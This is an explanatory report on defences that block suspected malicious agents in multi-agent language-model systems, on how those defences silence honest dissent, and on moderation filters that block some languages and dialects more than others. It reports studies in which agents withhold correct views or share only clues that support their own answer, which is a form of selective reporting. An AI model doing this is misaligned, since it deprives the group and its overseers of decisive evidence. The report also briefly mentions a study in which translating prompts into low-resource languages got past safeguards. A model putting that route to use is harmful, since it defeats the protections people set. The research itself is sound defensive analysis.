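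Whether a threshold avoids isolating honest agents depends on the scale of the scores. All the scores in the five-agent example are negative, so none would exceed a threshold of 0.5, and the scores may need rescaling before such a threshold is useful. If an operator rescaled each group's scores so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 1, the most unusual agent would always exceed the threshold, and the defence would again isolate an honest agent in every attack-free run.

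The right threshold also depends on how much honest agents normally differ. In BlindGuard's tests, all the agents in a group worked on the same question. The bank's income agent writes about payslips and its fraud agent about addresses, so their messages probably have less in common even when they agree about the applicant. An operator who copied a threshold from BlindGuard's tests could isolate an agent for doing a different job. Training BlindGuard on the bank's own normal traffic might reduce this problem if that traffic included enough cases where one agent had good reason to object.

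### Agreement as evidence

Another approach is to examine how the other agents responded. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems Against Corruptions via Node Contribution Backpropagation* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called Backward Propagation Detection, or BPD. In one set-up, five agents answer a question, comment on one another's answers and then revise their own. A language model outside the group compares each message with what its recipient writes next, and scores the message 1 if the two agree, −1 if they disagree and 0 if the response is neutral.

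BPD then scores each agent in every round, starting with the last. An agent scores 1 for the last round if its answer matches the system's final answer and −1 if it doesn't. For each earlier round, BPD takes every recipient of the agent's messages, multiplies the recipient's agreement by the recipient's score in the following round, and averages the results. It then averages each agent's scores over all the rounds. If an agent's average differs from the other agents' averages by 1.5 or more on average, BPD removes that agent's messages.

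Suppose four agents hold one answer, the fifth holds another, and none of them changes its mind. The four score 1 in every round and the fifth scores −1. The fifth agent's objections count in the majority's favour, because its disagreement (−1) multiplied by its own score (−1) gives 1. The difference of 2 between the scores is well above the threshold, so BPD flags the dissenter. Honest disagreement directly lowers an agent's score because the score is measured against the group's answer, which may be the mistake the dissenter was trying to correct.

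Now suppose the fifth agent's comments persuade the other four, who change their answers in the last round. The fifth agent averages 1 and the others average −1/3, because their earlier comments supported an answer they have since given up. The difference is about 1.33. At a threshold of 1.5, the fifth agent keeps its channels, but at 1.3, which Wu and colleagues also tried, BPD would isolate it even though it had just corrected the others. The method is meant to catch persuasive agents, because a successful attacker also has unusual influence, but its calculation can't distinguish lies from corrections if both are convincing.

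In Wu and colleagues' tests, BPD caught 96% of attackers at a threshold of 1.3 but also removed valid channels, and the groups answered 84% of questions correctly. At 1.5, they answered 87% correctly. At 1.7, BPD caught only 47% of attackers and accuracy fell to 82%. Accuracy on those questions was highest at the middle threshold, which avoided silencing too many agents or too few, but a group with more honest disagreement might need a different setting.

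One of the five agents was instructed to find and correct wrong answers. If it objects to an answer and the other agent keeps that answer to the end, the objection counts against the objector. That may be fair when the objection is wrong, but the outside model is instructed to judge only whether one agent agrees with the other, not which one is right. On 50 sampled messages, its scores matched those of human annotators 98% of the time with GPT-4o and 96% with DeepSeek-V3. This is good evidence that the model recognises agreement, but the comparison didn't test whether agreement is a sign of honesty.

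BPD also flags honest agents for believing an attacker. In cases where attackers knew how the scoring worked, Wu and colleagues found that the method had caught agents that were "easily misled" and had passed errors on. They regard this as a benefit, because isolating such agents can protect the final answer even if the attacker escapes detection. But BPD removes all of an isolated agent's messages, and an agent that was wrong about one point may still be the only source for another. In runs without an attack, accuracy changed by only one or two percentage points in either direction, so any honest agents that BPD isolated in those runs seldom decided the result.

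### Credit for good answers

*SentinelNet* (Feng and Pan, 2025) bases an agent's standing on the quality of what it writes. A small language model reads a question, a summary of the discussion and one agent's response, and gives the response a score called its credit. Feng and Pan trained the model on pairs of responses, one correct and one incorrect or manipulative, to give the correct response more credit.

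Under this scheme, disagreement alone need not lower an agent's credit. An agent that is right can outrank all the agents that contradict it, provided the scoring model can recognise that it is right. Of the four defences, this one gives a lone dissenter the best chance of being heard.

The scheme is harsher on honest mistakes. In one training example, agents read a passage about lightning and had to say which of four statements was untrue. The correct answer was the statement that swimming during a thunderstorm is a good idea. The low-quality response instead picked the statement that about one person a day dies from lightning in the United States, on the grounds that an average doesn't mean exactly one death each day. That argument is pedantic and wrong, but an honest agent could easily make it. A model trained on such pairs learns to give low credit to errors, and doesn't need to learn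 to tell whether they were deliberate.

The scoring model can also misjudge a correct answer that it can't interpret. It has 3 billion parameters, while the debating agents in Feng and Pan's tests had 72 billion, so the agents may have knowledge that the scoring model lacks. In the bank example, the scoring model would need information about the renumbered street, or would at least have to rate the explanation as plausible, to score the credit agent fairly.

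After each round, SentinelNet isolates the k agents with the lowest credit, where k is again a fixed number chosen by the operator. With no attacker present, it therefore isolates k honest agents in the first round, however good their answers are. Isolation is also permanent, so if k is 1 and a different agent comes last in each of three rounds, all three end up isolated. An agent isolated for one clumsy message in the first round can't return by writing a good one in the second, whereas G-Safeguard reassesses the agents at the end of every round.

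SentinelNet reduces this problem by giving each protected agent its own blocklist. A blocked agent can still reach any agent that hasn't blocked it, so one faulty judgement needn't silence it throughout the group. This helps less if all the protected agents use copies of the same scoring model, because they will tend to misjudge the same messages.

Feng and Pan report a false positive rate of 8% to 13% across six sets of questions, and they note that such errors can reduce the diversity of a group by excluding legitimate contributors. Their test groups had five honest agents and three malicious ones, so an average of 0.4 to 0.65 honest agents were wrongly flagged per group. Attackers could fill the lowest places in these groups, but if all eight agents were honest, SentinelNet would isolate at least one of them (12.5%) with k set to 1 and at least three (37.5%) with k set to 3.

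## How does a blocked message change what the group decides?

When a defence wrongly blocks a message or isolates an honest agent, the harm depends on whether another agent can supply the same content and on how the remaining agents behave when they no longer hear an objection.

### One missing clue

In a hidden-profile task, every member of a group knows a set of shared facts that point to a wrong answer, and each also holds private facts. The group can find the right answer only by pooling the private facts. The task goes back to a 1985 paper by Garold Stasser and William Titus. Groups of people often fail it because they rely on the shared facts.

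*Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on a version of the task. Five agents on a hiring panel must choose the candidate with more positive findings. They all read a briefing with one finding for the stronger candidate and three for the weaker. A typical panellist also has private notes with two findings for the stronger candidate and one for the weaker. It therefore sees three findings for the stronger candidate and four for the weaker, and picks the wrong person.

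If a colleague shares a new finding for the stronger candidate, the panellist has four findings for each candidate. A second new finding makes it five to four, and the panellist should change its recommendation. A filter that stopped either message would leave it with a tie. The panel could still recover, because five such panellists together hold ten private findings for the stronger candidate, and each can share one per round for three rounds. Any of the other findings would make up for the blocked one.

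Two other benchmarks in the study are more sensitive to lost messages. In HiddenBench, each private clue rules out one wrong option, so a blocked clue leaves a wrong option open, possibly the one the shared briefing favours. In MedEInst, five agents diagnose a patient from a description that points to the wrong disease, and at most three of them hold the one finding that changes the diagnosis. If only one agent holds it, a single false block keeps it out of the discussion.

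Having several agents with the same finding helps only if the filter doesn't make the same mistake on each of their messages. Suppose a filter wrongly stops 5% of messages that report the crucial finding. If one agent has the finding, the group misses it one time in 20. If three agents have it and the filter's errors are independent, the group misses it about one time in 8,000. But three agents reporting the same finding will probably use similar words, so a filter that stops one of their messages is likely to stop the others.

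Mansuri and colleagues found that teams on the hiring task almost never chose correctly unless the clues they had shared were enough to determine the answer. They didn't put a filter between the agents, but the result shows how much a group's decision depends on clues reaching its members.

### When agents hold back

A group can also miss an objection because the agent that disagrees never states it. Mansuri and colleagues built a mathematical model of this behaviour. Each agent in the model has a private belief and makes a public statement, and either can be right or wrong. In every round, an agent reads statements from several others. If most match its belief, it states that belief.

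If most of the messages an agent sees contradict its belief, it states the majority's view with probability c, the withholding rate. It then adopts that view as its own with probability a, the internalisation rate. An agent that states its own belief is more likely to reconsider it the more disagreement it sees. If it reconsiders, it reaches the right answer with probability r.

Reconsidering can also lead an agent away from the right answer. The net correction rate, γ, is the difference between the two effects:

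γ = ρ × (2r − 1)

Here ρ is the probability that an agent reconsiders when everyone it hears disagrees with it.

Now take a group in which almost every agent is wrong. A correct agent withholds its view with probability c, and then stays correct with probability 1 − a. With probability 1 − c it speaks, and each correct agent that speaks leads on average to 1 + γ correct agents, because it may persuade others but may also be talked out of its view. The correct minority therefore changes in size each round by a factor of

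c × (1 − a) + (1 − c) × (1 + γ)

This factor is greater than 1 only when c is below a threshold:

c* = γ ÷ (γ + a)

With a = 0.5, ρ = 1 and r = 0.8, γ is 0.6 and the threshold c* is about 0.55. Each round, a small correct minority grows by a factor of 1.16 if the withholding rate is 0.4, and shrinks to 0.83 of its size if the rate is 0.7. Statements lag beliefs by one round. Accounting for this lag changes the factors to about 1.11 and 0.87 but doesn't change the threshold.

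Above the threshold, a group that starts with a large enough correct majority still ends up right, as long as γ is positive, but a group can no longer recover when nearly everyone starts out wrong. Silence alone doesn't cause this loss. When a is 0, agents that go along with the majority in public keep the right belief and can state it later, so the threshold is 1.

Mansuri and colleagues tested the model with nine language models. They compared each agent's public answer with one it gave in a separate query, where they told it that no other agent would see the reply. They instructed some teams to answer honestly even if everyone else disagreed, told others that the team valued agreement, and gave the rest no instruction. Agents withheld more as the pressure to agree increased.

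In this study, the gain from discussion is the accuracy of the final majority minus that of the initial vote. This gain fell as withholding rose relative to a team's threshold, as the model predicts. HiddenBench and MedEInst showed the same pattern, but a third benchmark, MuSiQue, showed no clear relation.

Models that reason before answering withheld less, but they adopted the majority's answer more readily, which kept them above their thresholds under all three instructions. They also tended to share clues that supported their own answers and withhold clues that pointed to the correct one. A group of capable agents can therefore lose decisive evidence even without a filter, and an operator who blames the filter for every missing clue will overestimate its effect.

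To test whether withholding causes the loss, Mansuri and colleagues used software to set c for four of the models. At c = 1, the software rewrote each agent's public answer to match the majority view the agent had seen. The gain from discussion almost disappeared. The method itself partly produces this result, because a group can hardly form a new majority when its stated answers always copy the previous one.

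When c = 0, the software published each agent's private answer, which raised the gain only for GPT-4o-mini. The other three models' public and private answers already matched, so publishing the private ones revealed little hidden dissent.

The model also has weaknesses that matter for filters. It assumes that agents reconsider in proportion to the disagreement they see, but this pattern held in only a minority of settings when the researchers checked it by shuffling the disagreement in their transcripts. Groups with a wrong initial majority also recovered more often than the model predicted. These recoveries happened when private clues reached the group, and the model represents only whether statements are right, not the evidence behind them.

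### From withheld messages to blocked ones

Mansuri and colleagues don't model filters. The adaptation below is a new, unpublished calculation that nobody has tested on real agents.

Suppose all agents speak freely, so c is 0, and a filter drops a share f of the minority's statements but delivers all of the majority's. An agent whose statement the filter drops keeps its belief unless the majority talks it out of it. A small correct minority then changes in size each round by a factor of

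1 + ρ × [r × (1 − f) − (1 − r)]

The term r × (1 − f) represents the agents that the minority wins over with the messages that get through. The term 1 − r represents the minority agents that the majority wins over. The minority grows only if

f < (2r − 1) ÷ r

With r = 0.8, the correct minority would grow as long as the filter dropped less than three quarters of its statements. With r = 0.6, the limit is one third of its statements. If r is 0.5 or less, the minority doesn't grow even without a filter.

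The limit of 0.75 is higher than the withholding threshold of 0.55 because, with these values, an agent is more likely to give up its view after repeating the majority's answer (a = 0.5) than after speaking up and hearing opposition (1 − r = 0.2). But agents that face a filter may also withhold their views. If they do so 40% of the time, the factor becomes 1.16 − 0.48f, and the minority stops growing once the filter drops a third of the statements its members do make. A filter that seemed safe in a group of outspoken agents could therefore prevent recovery in a group that an operator told to value agreement.

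If the filter also drops some of the majority's statements, the result depends on the ratio of the two delivery rates. With r = 0.8, the minority's statements must get through at more than a quarter of the majority's rate. A filter that blocked the same share of each side's statements would leave the balance of opinion unchanged, however high its false positive rate, provided agents still received enough messages to judge that balance. A filter with a lower false positive rate could do more harm if its errors fell mainly on dissent, as may well happen with detectors that treat distance from the group as suspicious.

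When a defence isolates every member of the minority, f is 1. If ρ is also 1, the factor is r, so with r = 0.8 the minority shrinks by a fifth each round because its members still read the majority's messages. Blocking their incoming messages as well would preserve their beliefs, but no other agent would benefit from them.

The calculation assumes a large group, two possible answers and a small correct minority. It also assumes that each agent hears from a random sample of at least three others, that the filter's errors are independent, and that nobody notices missing messages. The bank's five agents don't fit this description. If the credit agent is the only one that knows about the street, the filter either delivers or blocks that agent's correction, and there is no gradual growth to measure.

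The value of r is also uncertain. Mansuri and colleagues estimated it at close to 1 for each model and instruction, which would put the limit on f near 1 as well. However, their estimates depended on how they asked for private answers, and the net correction rate on MuSiQue was negative in every setting. Because the model does not account for evidence, the calculation also probably understates the harm when a filter blocks the message with the decisive clue.

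### How often the minority is right

The harm from blocking dissent also depends on how often dissenters are right and whether the others would listen. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) studied this with logic puzzles in which agents had to work out which characters were lying. Debate helped groups solve many more puzzles, for example raising the share solved from 17% to 69% on puzzles with four characters.

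Agents that started in a majority with the wrong answer rarely switched to the right one. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 34.4% of cases, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in as few as 3.6%. Yet these switches contributed more to the group's final accuracy than any other kind of change. A filter that blocks a correct objection would therefore often make no difference, because the majority would have ignored the objection anyway. But it would sometimes prevent the kind of change that helps accuracy most.

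*Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a lone dissenter is right. Three agents built on models from different companies debated 1,754 questions from six benchmarks. After two rounds, they were still split two to one on 686 questions, and the lone agent was right on 175 of these, or 25.5%. The share was lowest, at 14%, on questions about what a pronoun refers to and highest, at 47%, on one set of commonsense questions.

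Always siding with the lone agent would have lowered accuracy by 19 percentage points. The researchers also asked GPT-4o to read each debate and decide whether to overturn the vote. It overturned 164 votes and was right in 70 of those cases (42.7%), which made the group slightly less accurate than leaving every vote alone. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o misses the same things the debaters miss. If so, adding another language model as a referee is a poor way to recover correct minority answers.

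A small classifier trained on features of the debate, such as how much support each side's reasoning received from other agents, worked better. It overturned 48 votes, 39 of them correctly, and raised accuracy by 1.7 points, but it left 136 of the 175 correct minorities outvoted. The researchers tuned its threshold separately for each benchmark, using the same results they report, so it may do worse on new questions. With the best single threshold for all six benchmarks, the gain was 1.1 points.

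These results support majority voting as a default when agents still disagree after a debate, but they give weaker support for blocking the minority's messages during the debate. A referee needs good reason to think the minority is right to overturn a vote safely. Delivering a message needs less justification because it only gives the other agents a chance to consider it.

Suppose the minority is right in 25 of 100 disputes. If correct minorities persuade the group 40% of the time and wrong ones 10% of the time, letting them speak turns 10 wrong decisions into right ones and 7.5 right decisions into wrong ones. The group gains overall, even though the minority is usually wrong. If wrong minorities persuaded the group 20% of the time, it would lose 15 right decisions and gain only 10, so blocking the minority's messages would be better. The result depends on how much more persuasive true messages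 are than false ones, and a skilled attacker will try to reduce that difference.

### Agreement without persuasion

An operator who looks for wrongly blocked objections by reviewing cases in which the agents still disagree may find few cases to review after just one round of debate. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026), seven language models judged whether computer programs were correct, first independently and then after reading one another's verdicts and reasons. On the 291 programs that Shu could follow throughout, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2% in one round, while accuracy rose by less than a percentage point.

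Before the debate, the panel was wrong about 24 programs, and the judges were divided on 16 of them. After three rounds of debate, the panel was wrong about 22, and the judges were unanimous on all of them. In one case, a judge that had correctly found a bug withdrew its objection, citing the majority's verdict.

Shu also tried replacing one judge's vote with the result of running the program on a fifth of its tests. Before the debate, this corrected the panel's decision on two programs. After one round of debate, it changed no decisions, because one vote can reverse a panel of seven only when the panel is split four to three. If a filter blocks an objection before the agents converge, a later check that adds only one vote may not change the group's decision.

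Messages from other agents explain only part of this agreement. When Shu asked the judges to reconsider without seeing their peers' opinions, unanimity rose 79.6% as much as in a full debate. Blocking every message would therefore not have preserved most of the disagreement. Showing the judges their peers' verdicts without the reasons produced 91.5% of the full debate's rise. A summariser that kept verdicts and dropped reasons could therefore leave a group almost as united, but with less evidence behind its agreement.

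Shu dropped more than half of the original 600 programs because, for each one, the software couldn't interpret at least one judge's reply. The judges had disagreed more about the dropped programs than about those that remained, so the figures mostly describe easier cases. Unanimity also rose sharply when Shu left out the judge responsible for most of the uninterpretable replies, and in a smaller test on maths problems.

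Agents that join a majority may still retain traces of their earlier view. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) asked models questions that required an unstated intermediate step, such as naming the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located. After the model answered correctly, three scripted agents all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome. Between 8% and 90% of the tested agents then switched to that answer, depending on the model.

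Ni and Zou used a technique that decodes a model's internal activity into the words it is poised to produce. In Qwen3.5-4B agents that had given in, the original intermediate step, such as Spain, ranked among the top 100 candidates 85 percentage points more often than an unrelated place did. The gap was 24 and 22 points for two other models and only 3 for Llama 3.1 8B.

Ni and Zou found that hiding an agent's own earlier answer changed how often it gave in to the majority. The rate rose from 8% to 89% for Qwen3.5-4B and also rose for two other models, but it fell from 90% to 71% for Llama. A filter that deletes blocked messages from a shared transcript could have a similar effect, because it would hide an objection from the agent that made it as well as from the others. Some agents might then be more likely to join the majority. This is an inference, since Ni and Zou didn't test a filter.

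The decoded traces don't prove that an agent still believes its original answer, and they aren't a reliable way to recover better decisions. Ni and Zou compared the majority of stated answers with the majority of decoded answers in free debates. After the first round, the stated majority was at least as accurate as the decoded majority for all four models.

### When blocking helps

Blocking a minority's messages can protect a group that is already right. The same model gives a rough estimate of this effect, with ρ = 1, r = 0.8 and agents that speak freely. The table shows the factor by which a small minority grows or shrinks each round, ignoring the lag between beliefs and statements.

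| Share of minority statements dropped | Correct minority in a wrong group | Wrong minority in a correct group |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.60 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 75% | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.80 | 0.20 |

An honest but mistaken minority shrinks quickly even without a filter, because its members reconsider when they hear the majority. The filter only speeds this up. A correct minority would otherwise grow, but complete blocking makes it shrink. If these values were realistic, operators would gain little by filtering honest mistakes and could lose a great deal by filtering corrections.

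The table doesn't apply to attackers, which don't reconsider and can repeat a false claim for as long as the operator lets them. Isolation has its strongest support when used against attackers, as G-Safeguard's results against misinformation showed.

Cutting messages can also help when no agent is malicious. In *Group Perspective Matters*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a controller called DEAR to choose which of the other agents' responses each agent reads in the next round. On the model Qwen3-8B, groups with DEAR averaged 72.3% on four sets of maths problems, compared with 65.3% when all agents read one another's responses. On four sets of general questions, they averaged 73.7%, compared with 65.5%. DEAR also adjusts how varied each agent's output is, so not all of the gain comes from cutting messages. But accuracy fell when the researchers overrode DEAR's choices, either by letting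 all agents read one another's responses or by stopping all communication.

Like BlindGuard, DEAR starts from how similar the agents' responses are. But the researchers rewarded DEAR for correct final answers, so it could learn to deliver a dissenting response when that helped the group. They warn that simpler filters, which pass on only confident or fluent reasoning, can make agents more likely to follow a wrong majority. Language models are often confident when they are wrong, so such a filter could deliver the majority's mistake and block a correct but hesitant objection.

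## Whose messages are blocked most often?

The harm from a filter's mistakes also depends on whose words it stops.

### How a person's language reaches the filter

A filter may treat people differently even though agents probably write in much the same standard prose whoever they act for, because agents also pass on other people's words. At the bank, the intake agent might quote the baker's covering letter, which she wrote in a dialect of English. The agent also has to give her name and the name of her shop, and either may suggest a religion or an ethnic background. If some of her accounts are in Arabic, the agent might forward the original or a translation in which a harmless idiom reads like a threat. Even a full paraphrase keeps the topic, so if her income fell after racist threats against the shop, no agent can explain the fall without mentioning the threats.

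Paraphrasing the baker's message in standard English would hide her dialect from the filter, but it might also change what she said. In an open network, she could have her own agent, which might write in her language or imitate her style.

The measurements of unequal blocking below come from filters on text written by people, not messages between agents. Applying them to agents is an inference, which is strongest when an agent quotes a person word for word.

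### Eleven languages and five filters

Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five open systems on short statements in eleven languages. They took the statements from HateCheck, an English test suite for hate speech detectors, and from its counterpart in ten other languages.

Each language had 882 to 973 harmless contrast cases, which resemble hate speech on the surface. Some mention a minority neutrally, some use profanity for emphasis, and others quote a hateful remark to object to it. Another 138 to 145 cases per language express hatred without slurs, profanity or explicit insults. A filter that correctly identified the purpose of each statement would pass the contrast cases and flag this implicit hate.

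The simplest system was a lexicon, which flags any text that contains a word from a list of offensive terms. The second was a toxicity classifier trained on fourteen languages, including eight of the eleven. The other three were guard models: a smaller and a larger version of Qwen3Guard, and PolyGuard, which was trained on all eleven languages.

| System | Harmless cases flagged, by language | Gap between languages (points) | Gap expected by chance (points) | Implicit hate missed |
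|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexicon | 0% (Hindi) to 52.7% (English) | 52.7 | 8.5 | 54.3% to 100% |
| Toxicity classifier | 39.1% (Dutch) to 61.8% (Mandarin) | 22.6 | 10.1 | 18.6% to 54.3% |
| Qwen3Guard, small | 22.7% (Hindi) to 49.9% (German) | 9.9 without Hindi | 11.6 | 15.0% to 72.1% |
| Qwen3Guard, larger | 19.9% (Hindi) to 31.1% (Polish) | 11.2 | 11.6 | 8.6% to 77.1% |
| PolyGuard | 56.7% (Hindi) to 69.0% (Arabic) | 12.3 | 12.6 | 0.7% to 40.0% |

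The classifier flagged between 39% and 62% of the harmless cases in every language. The lexicon flagged the most in English and Mandarin, where its word list matched the most text.

Even if a filter treated all languages alike, there would almost always be some gap between the highest and lowest of the eleven measured error rates, because of chance. For example, with ten languages, 100 cases in each and a true error rate of 10% in every language, the expected gap is 9.2 percentage points. Sabadin and colleagues therefore shuffled the results between languages thousands of times to see how large a gap chance would produce.

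By this test, the lexicon and the classifier really did flag more harmless text in some languages than in others. The larger Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard flagged too much in every language, with no clear difference between languages, and the small Qwen3Guard differed only in Hindi. This weakens one of the paper's main claims, that the language PolyGuard over-flags most is also the one it protects least. PolyGuard flagged the most harmless cases in Arabic, at 69.0%, but it flagged 65.4% in German, and a difference that size could easily be chance. The evidence that it protected Arabic speakers less is stronger. It missed 15.9% of implicit hate in Arabic and at most 5.7% in the nine languages other than Arabic and Hindi.

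The Hindi results show how a low false positive rate can mislead. The Hindi test cases are in Latin script, which many people use online, but the lexicon lists Hindi words in Devanagari, so it flagged none of the harmless cases and missed all of the hate. The guard models also flagged fewer harmless cases and missed more hate in Hindi than in any other language tested. An auditor who counted only false blocks would conclude that these filters treated Hindi speakers best.

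When a filter misses harmful messages, it can later end up blocking more harmless ones. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Yong, Menghini and Bach, in which translating unsafe prompts into languages with little training data raised the share that got past a model's safeguards from under 1% to 79%. If attackers at the bank learned to hide instructions in such a language, the operator might make the filter stricter for it. Without better training data, the stricter filter would also block more honest messages in that language.

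Better models don't necessarily fix this. In nine of the languages, the average AUROC for ranking implicit hate above harmless cases rose from 0.65 for the small Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for the larger one. In Arabic and Hindi, it stayed between 0.54 and 0.59, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Individual native speakers judged the Arabic cases with a balanced accuracy of 0.86 (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless cases), so those cases can be understood.

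The error rates in the table are far higher than an operator should expect on ordinary messages, because the test's creators chose harmless cases that are easy to confuse with hate. The test also used the guard models outside their intended task, which is judging requests to a language model. The researchers have ties to a company that develops the kind of moderation tools the paper favours, though they tested none of its products.

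### Dialects of English

Sabadin and colleagues found that the best-documented bias affects African American English, even though English is the language with the most training data. In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues showed that models trained on common hate speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Annotators who were told a tweet's likely dialect were less inclined to call it offensive, so part of the bias came from the models' training labels.

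In *DIA-HARM*, Lucas, Murtagh and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of dialects, though with disinformation detectors. They used software with 189 grammatical rules to convert true and false news items and posts into 50 English dialects, including Jamaican, Nigerian, Indian and Scottish English. One rule turns "will join forces" into "finna join forces". They ran 16 detectors on roughly 195,000 texts. On human-written text, most detectors trained only on standard American English lost 1.4 to 3.6 points of F1, a score that reflects both missed fakes and false alarms.

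A fall in F1 doesn't show which of these errors increased, and that depended on the training data. Detectors trained only on standard English missed more disinformation in 33 of the 50 dialects than in standard English. Detectors trained on dialect texts flagged more true statements in 43 dialects. Those trained on both flagged more true statements in all 50, by 11.3 points on average, although one older detector accounted for much of that rise. An operator who retrains a filter to protect dialect speakers may therefore block more of their true statements.

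Lucas and colleagues also examined 31,189 errors that appeared only after the conversion to dialect. Wrongly flagged true statements outnumbered missed falsehoods by 6.5 to 1. In 81% of these false alarms, the detector's confidence was above 0.95, so raising the threshold moderately would unblock few of the messages. Some general language models prompted to act as detectors gave no verdict on up to 98% of dialect texts. An operator who used such a model to filter messages between agents would have to decide whether to deliver or block those that received no verdict.

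The test texts were converted into these dialects rather than written by people who speak them. One of the published conversions turns "Our democracy is" into "Our democracys are", which a detector may treat as a spelling mistake. Lucas and colleagues expect natural dialect to cause more errors than their conversions, because it also differs in vocabulary and style, but they didn't test this.

### Matched sentences

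A difference in error rates can come from the people mentioned or from the kinds of sentence in the test. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) separated these two causes using 421 HateCheck templates. Each template has seven versions that differ only in the group named: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims or immigrants. Four language models classified every version.

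On the full test suite, the model GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Of the 13 statements about Black people that it wrongly flagged, 8 involved reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves without hostility. The test suite contains such sentences for only some of the groups. On the matched templates, the model's false positive rate for statements about Black people was only 3.6 percentage points above the average for the other groups (confidence interval 0.2 to 7.8).

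The model mostly wasn't reacting to the mention of Black people, so it wouldn't help much if an operator hid the group's name. People who use reclaimed slurs would still have more of their messages blocked. A matched test measures only the effect of the group's name, not all the errors that affect these people's messages.

Missed hate speech followed a different pattern. Even when statements used the same template, a model called Hy4 missed hate against women 8.3 percentage points more often than hate against other groups. Its explanations tended to describe hatred of women as personal dislike. Adding a definition of hate speech that lists sex as a protected characteristic didn't close the gap.

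MiniMax M3.1 Flash also wrongly flagged 27 of 173 statements that quoted hate speech in order to challenge it, at about the same rate for every group. This error could matter a great deal to agents that quote documents. If the baker's agent quoted the threats against her shop, a filter that makes this error might block the account of what happened to her. People who are threatened more often would lose more messages, even if the filter makes the error equally often for every group.

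### Stated identity and dialect

Dialect doesn't always make a model more restrictive. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked two models to complete sentences about gender, race, religion and politics. Some requests described the user as a Black, White or Singaporean man working as a sales executive. Others omitted the identity and gave the instruction in African American English or Singlish (colloquial Singaporean English). A control request used standard English.

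Of the two models, Qwen-3-VL-8B refused nothing. Gemma-3-12B failed to complete a sentence 1,743 times, but only 38 of these failures were outright refusals. The rest were evasions, such as a request for the full prompt. Out of about 2,200 prompts per version, Gemma evaded 630 when the user said he was Black, 116 when the instruction was in African American English, and 16 when it was in Singlish.

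The paper calls this drop a "dialect jailbreak", but only one of the two dialects reduced evasions compared with the control version, which produced 95. Singlish lowered the number, while African American English slightly raised it. The stated White and Singaporean identities together produced 848, which suggests that much of the effect came from including a personal profile. The researchers also wrote the dialect instructions themselves, including "hit with a me a quick lil' one-sentence response", which few speakers would write.

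These refusals came from a model, not a filter. But if filters behave similarly, an agent that attached a label such as "the applicant is a Black woman" to its messages could cause more filtering errors than one that quoted the applicant's own words. The bank could test this by sending the same messages with and without the label.

### The same gap over several checks

A small difference in error rates grows when messages pass several checks. Suppose, as before, that the bank's filter wrongly stops 2% of messages that quote applicants writing in standard English and 6% of messages that quote everyone else. If each application needs five such messages and the errors are independent, the chance of losing at least one is

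standard English: 1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6%

everyone else: 1 − 0.94⁵ = 26.6%

The gap grows from 4 percentage points to 17, although the ratio between the groups falls slightly, from 3 to about 2.8.

Errors add up more slowly when they tend to occur together. If the same filter checks an unchanged message five times, it will usually give the same verdict each time, and the rates stay at 2% and 6%. Using different models helps less than an operator might hope. Wang and Song found 26 statements that all four of their models misclassified, whereas independent errors would have produced about 2.7. In 24 of the 26, the models flagged abuse that wasn't aimed at a protected group, which doesn't count as hate speech under the test suite's definition. The models all applied a broader definition, so a second model would not have caught the first one's mistake.

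An intermediate case is probably more realistic. Suppose each check wrongly stops 1% of ordinary messages and half of those containing a particular dialect phrase. If the phrase occurs in 2% of one group's messages and 10% of another's, a single check stops about 2% of the first group's messages and 6% of the second's. If every message must pass five such checks, and the checks err independently on any given message, the shares stopped rise to 6.7% and 14.1%.

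Nearly all messages with the phrase (97%) would fail at least one of the five checks, compared with 5% of the others. The filters in this example have no information about who wrote a message and treat the phrase the same way for everyone. The inequality comes entirely from how often each group uses the phrase. An average could easily hide this inequality, because most of the second group's messages would get through.

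### Two fairness measures that conflict

A bank that wanted to treat groups equally would have to choose which measure to equalize. One option is the false positive rate, so that a legitimate message has the same chance of being blocked whichever group's words it carries. Another is precision, the share of blocked messages that were malicious, so that a block is equally good evidence of an attack for every group. Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, include gaps in both among the standard measures of fairness and attribute these measures to a 2017 paper by Alexandra Chouldechova on predicting reoffending.

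The two measures generally conflict when the groups have different base rates, meaning different shares of malicious messages. If p is the base rate, t the share of malicious messages that the filter catches and f its false positive rate, then

precision = p × t ÷ [p × t + (1 − p) × f]

With the same t and f for every group, precision rises with p.

Suppose the bank's agents send 1,000 messages that quote English documents and 1,000 that quote Arabic ones. Attackers mostly plant instructions in English documents, so 100 of the English messages are malicious, compared with 20 of the Arabic ones. The filter catches 90% of the attacks and wrongly blocks 5% of the legitimate messages in each group.

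| | English documents | Arabic documents |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious messages | 100 | 20 |
| Malicious messages blocked | 90 | 18 |
| Legitimate messages blocked | 45 of 900 | 49 of 980 |
| False positive rate | 5% | 5% |
| Precision | 67% | 27% |

The filter could block only 9 legitimate Arabic messages if it were to reach 67% precision in Arabic while still catching 18 attacks. Its false positive rate would be 0.9% for the Arabic messages, compared with 5% for the English ones.

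Changing the share of attacks caught isn't a good solution. With 49 false blocks, the filter's precision on the Arabic messages would be at most 29%, even if it caught all 20 attacks. The bank could lower precision on the English messages to match, but the filter would then have to let through about 83 of the 100 English attacks. Both measures can be equal without letting so many attacks through if the base rates are equal or the filter never blocks a legitimate message.

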